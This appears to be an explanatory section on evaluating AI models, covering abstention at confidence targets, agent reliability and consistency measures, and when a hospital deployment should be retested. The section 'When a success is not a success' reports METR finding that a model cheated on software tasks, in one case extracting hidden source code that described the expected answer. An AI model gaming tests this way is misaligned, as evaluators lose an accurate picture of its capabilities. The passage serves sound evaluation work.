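Abstention measures how a model acts when it is uncertain, which its stated confidence doesn't show. A model might attach a quite accurate confidence of 30% to an answer and still give that answer to anyone who asks. Comparing its behaviour at different targets can reveal this without requiring it to state a number.

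But a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the target. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate, which fell by 0.8 points.

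Some models' decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a target of 50% should not answer it at 90%, unless its confidence in the answer has changed. Without the added line, one version made decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could justify on up to 40% of the questions.

The models' poor estimates of their own chances of being right can't fully explain this. In another experiment, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked whether they would give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the target exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

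These were small models, and others do respond somewhat to targets. According to Moon, the four models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a model that gave its own confidence too little weight, so that an extra point of confidence offset only about two thirds of a point in the target.

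Instead of letting the model decide when to abstain, a developer could estimate the probability that each answer is right and withhold those below the target. Moon tried this using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer being true, and corrected that probability with labelled examples. At a target of 50%, this worked better than the "I abstain" instruction when the labels came from the same questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the method did worse than the instruction at a target of 75%. Abstention methods therefore need to be tested on new domains, just as detectors do.

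### Agents and repeated runs

An agent takes many steps to complete a task, such as searching a database and then issuing a refund, and it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of an agent's reliability, grouped under four headings:

- consistency: whether repeated attempts have similar outcomes, steps and costs
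- robustness: whether the agent copes with rephrased instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats
- predictability: whether its stated confidence is calibrated and separates successes from failures
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

One study tested 15 models on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 customer service tasks, running every task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

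Two agents with a 60% success rate can therefore have very different consistency scores. One might always succeed on 60 of 100 tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every task. The first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. If the second agent's attempts are independent, it has only about an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. It could be more useful than the first if someone can easily check each attempt, but worse if every attempt takes effect immediately.

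Five runs per task are enough to identify a very erratic agent, but they give only a rough consistency score. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is 0. Repeating tasks also doesn't widen the range of tasks tested. The 130 customer service results for each agent came from only 26 tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions would score 0.75. Faulty tools and altered formats had little effect on most models' accuracy, but many models were sensitive to rewording.

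Over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration improved noticeably, but measuring it alone would have missed that the ability to separate successes from failures did not improve on the general assistant tasks. Some of the newest models were worse at it.

Rabanser and colleagues' overall score depends partly on accuracy because it uses the Brier score for predictability, though they describe their measures as independent of accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always says "95%" has a better Brier score than one that is right half the time and always says "50%", though both are calibrated and neither can identify its own failures. Some of the improvement in predictability could therefore come from higher accuracy.

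The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. That is also a good reason to look at the separate measures for any serious decision. The requirements should be stricter when no person reviews the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but a bad choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

### When a success is not a success

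An agent can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026, the research organisation METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to complete software tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

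The result depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which two are honest successes, four are honest failures and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester leaves those attempts out and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last is above the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon.

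METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for estimating what the model will achieve within the rules. This method may underestimate what the model could do, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

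Choosing the counting rule in advance would prevent a tester from picking the most favorable result, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A report should therefore give the results under each counting rule, the cheating rate, and the instructions.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was at the time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests because databases move, tools change and an agent's reliability may decline without anyone noticing. The hospital has reason to test again when:

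- the company replaces or retrains the model
- someone changes the prompt, the database or the agent's tools
- nurses start asking different kinds of question
- staff find a type of error that the original labels did not cover.

If only the mix of questions has changed, the hospital may be able to reweight its existing results for each domain. For a new kind of question, it needs new labels. If the company has replaced the model, the hospital also has to check any detector, since a threshold or probe that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

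Companies can change a model without telling their users, so regular checks are useful even when nothing seems to have changed. Small checks catch only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the hospital would need about 290 independent answers before the change and another 290 after it. Asking the same questions both times usually reduces this number, because the two samples then don't differ in difficulty. But if those questions have become public, the new model may have been trained on the answers, so the hospital should keep some of its questions private and add new ones each time.
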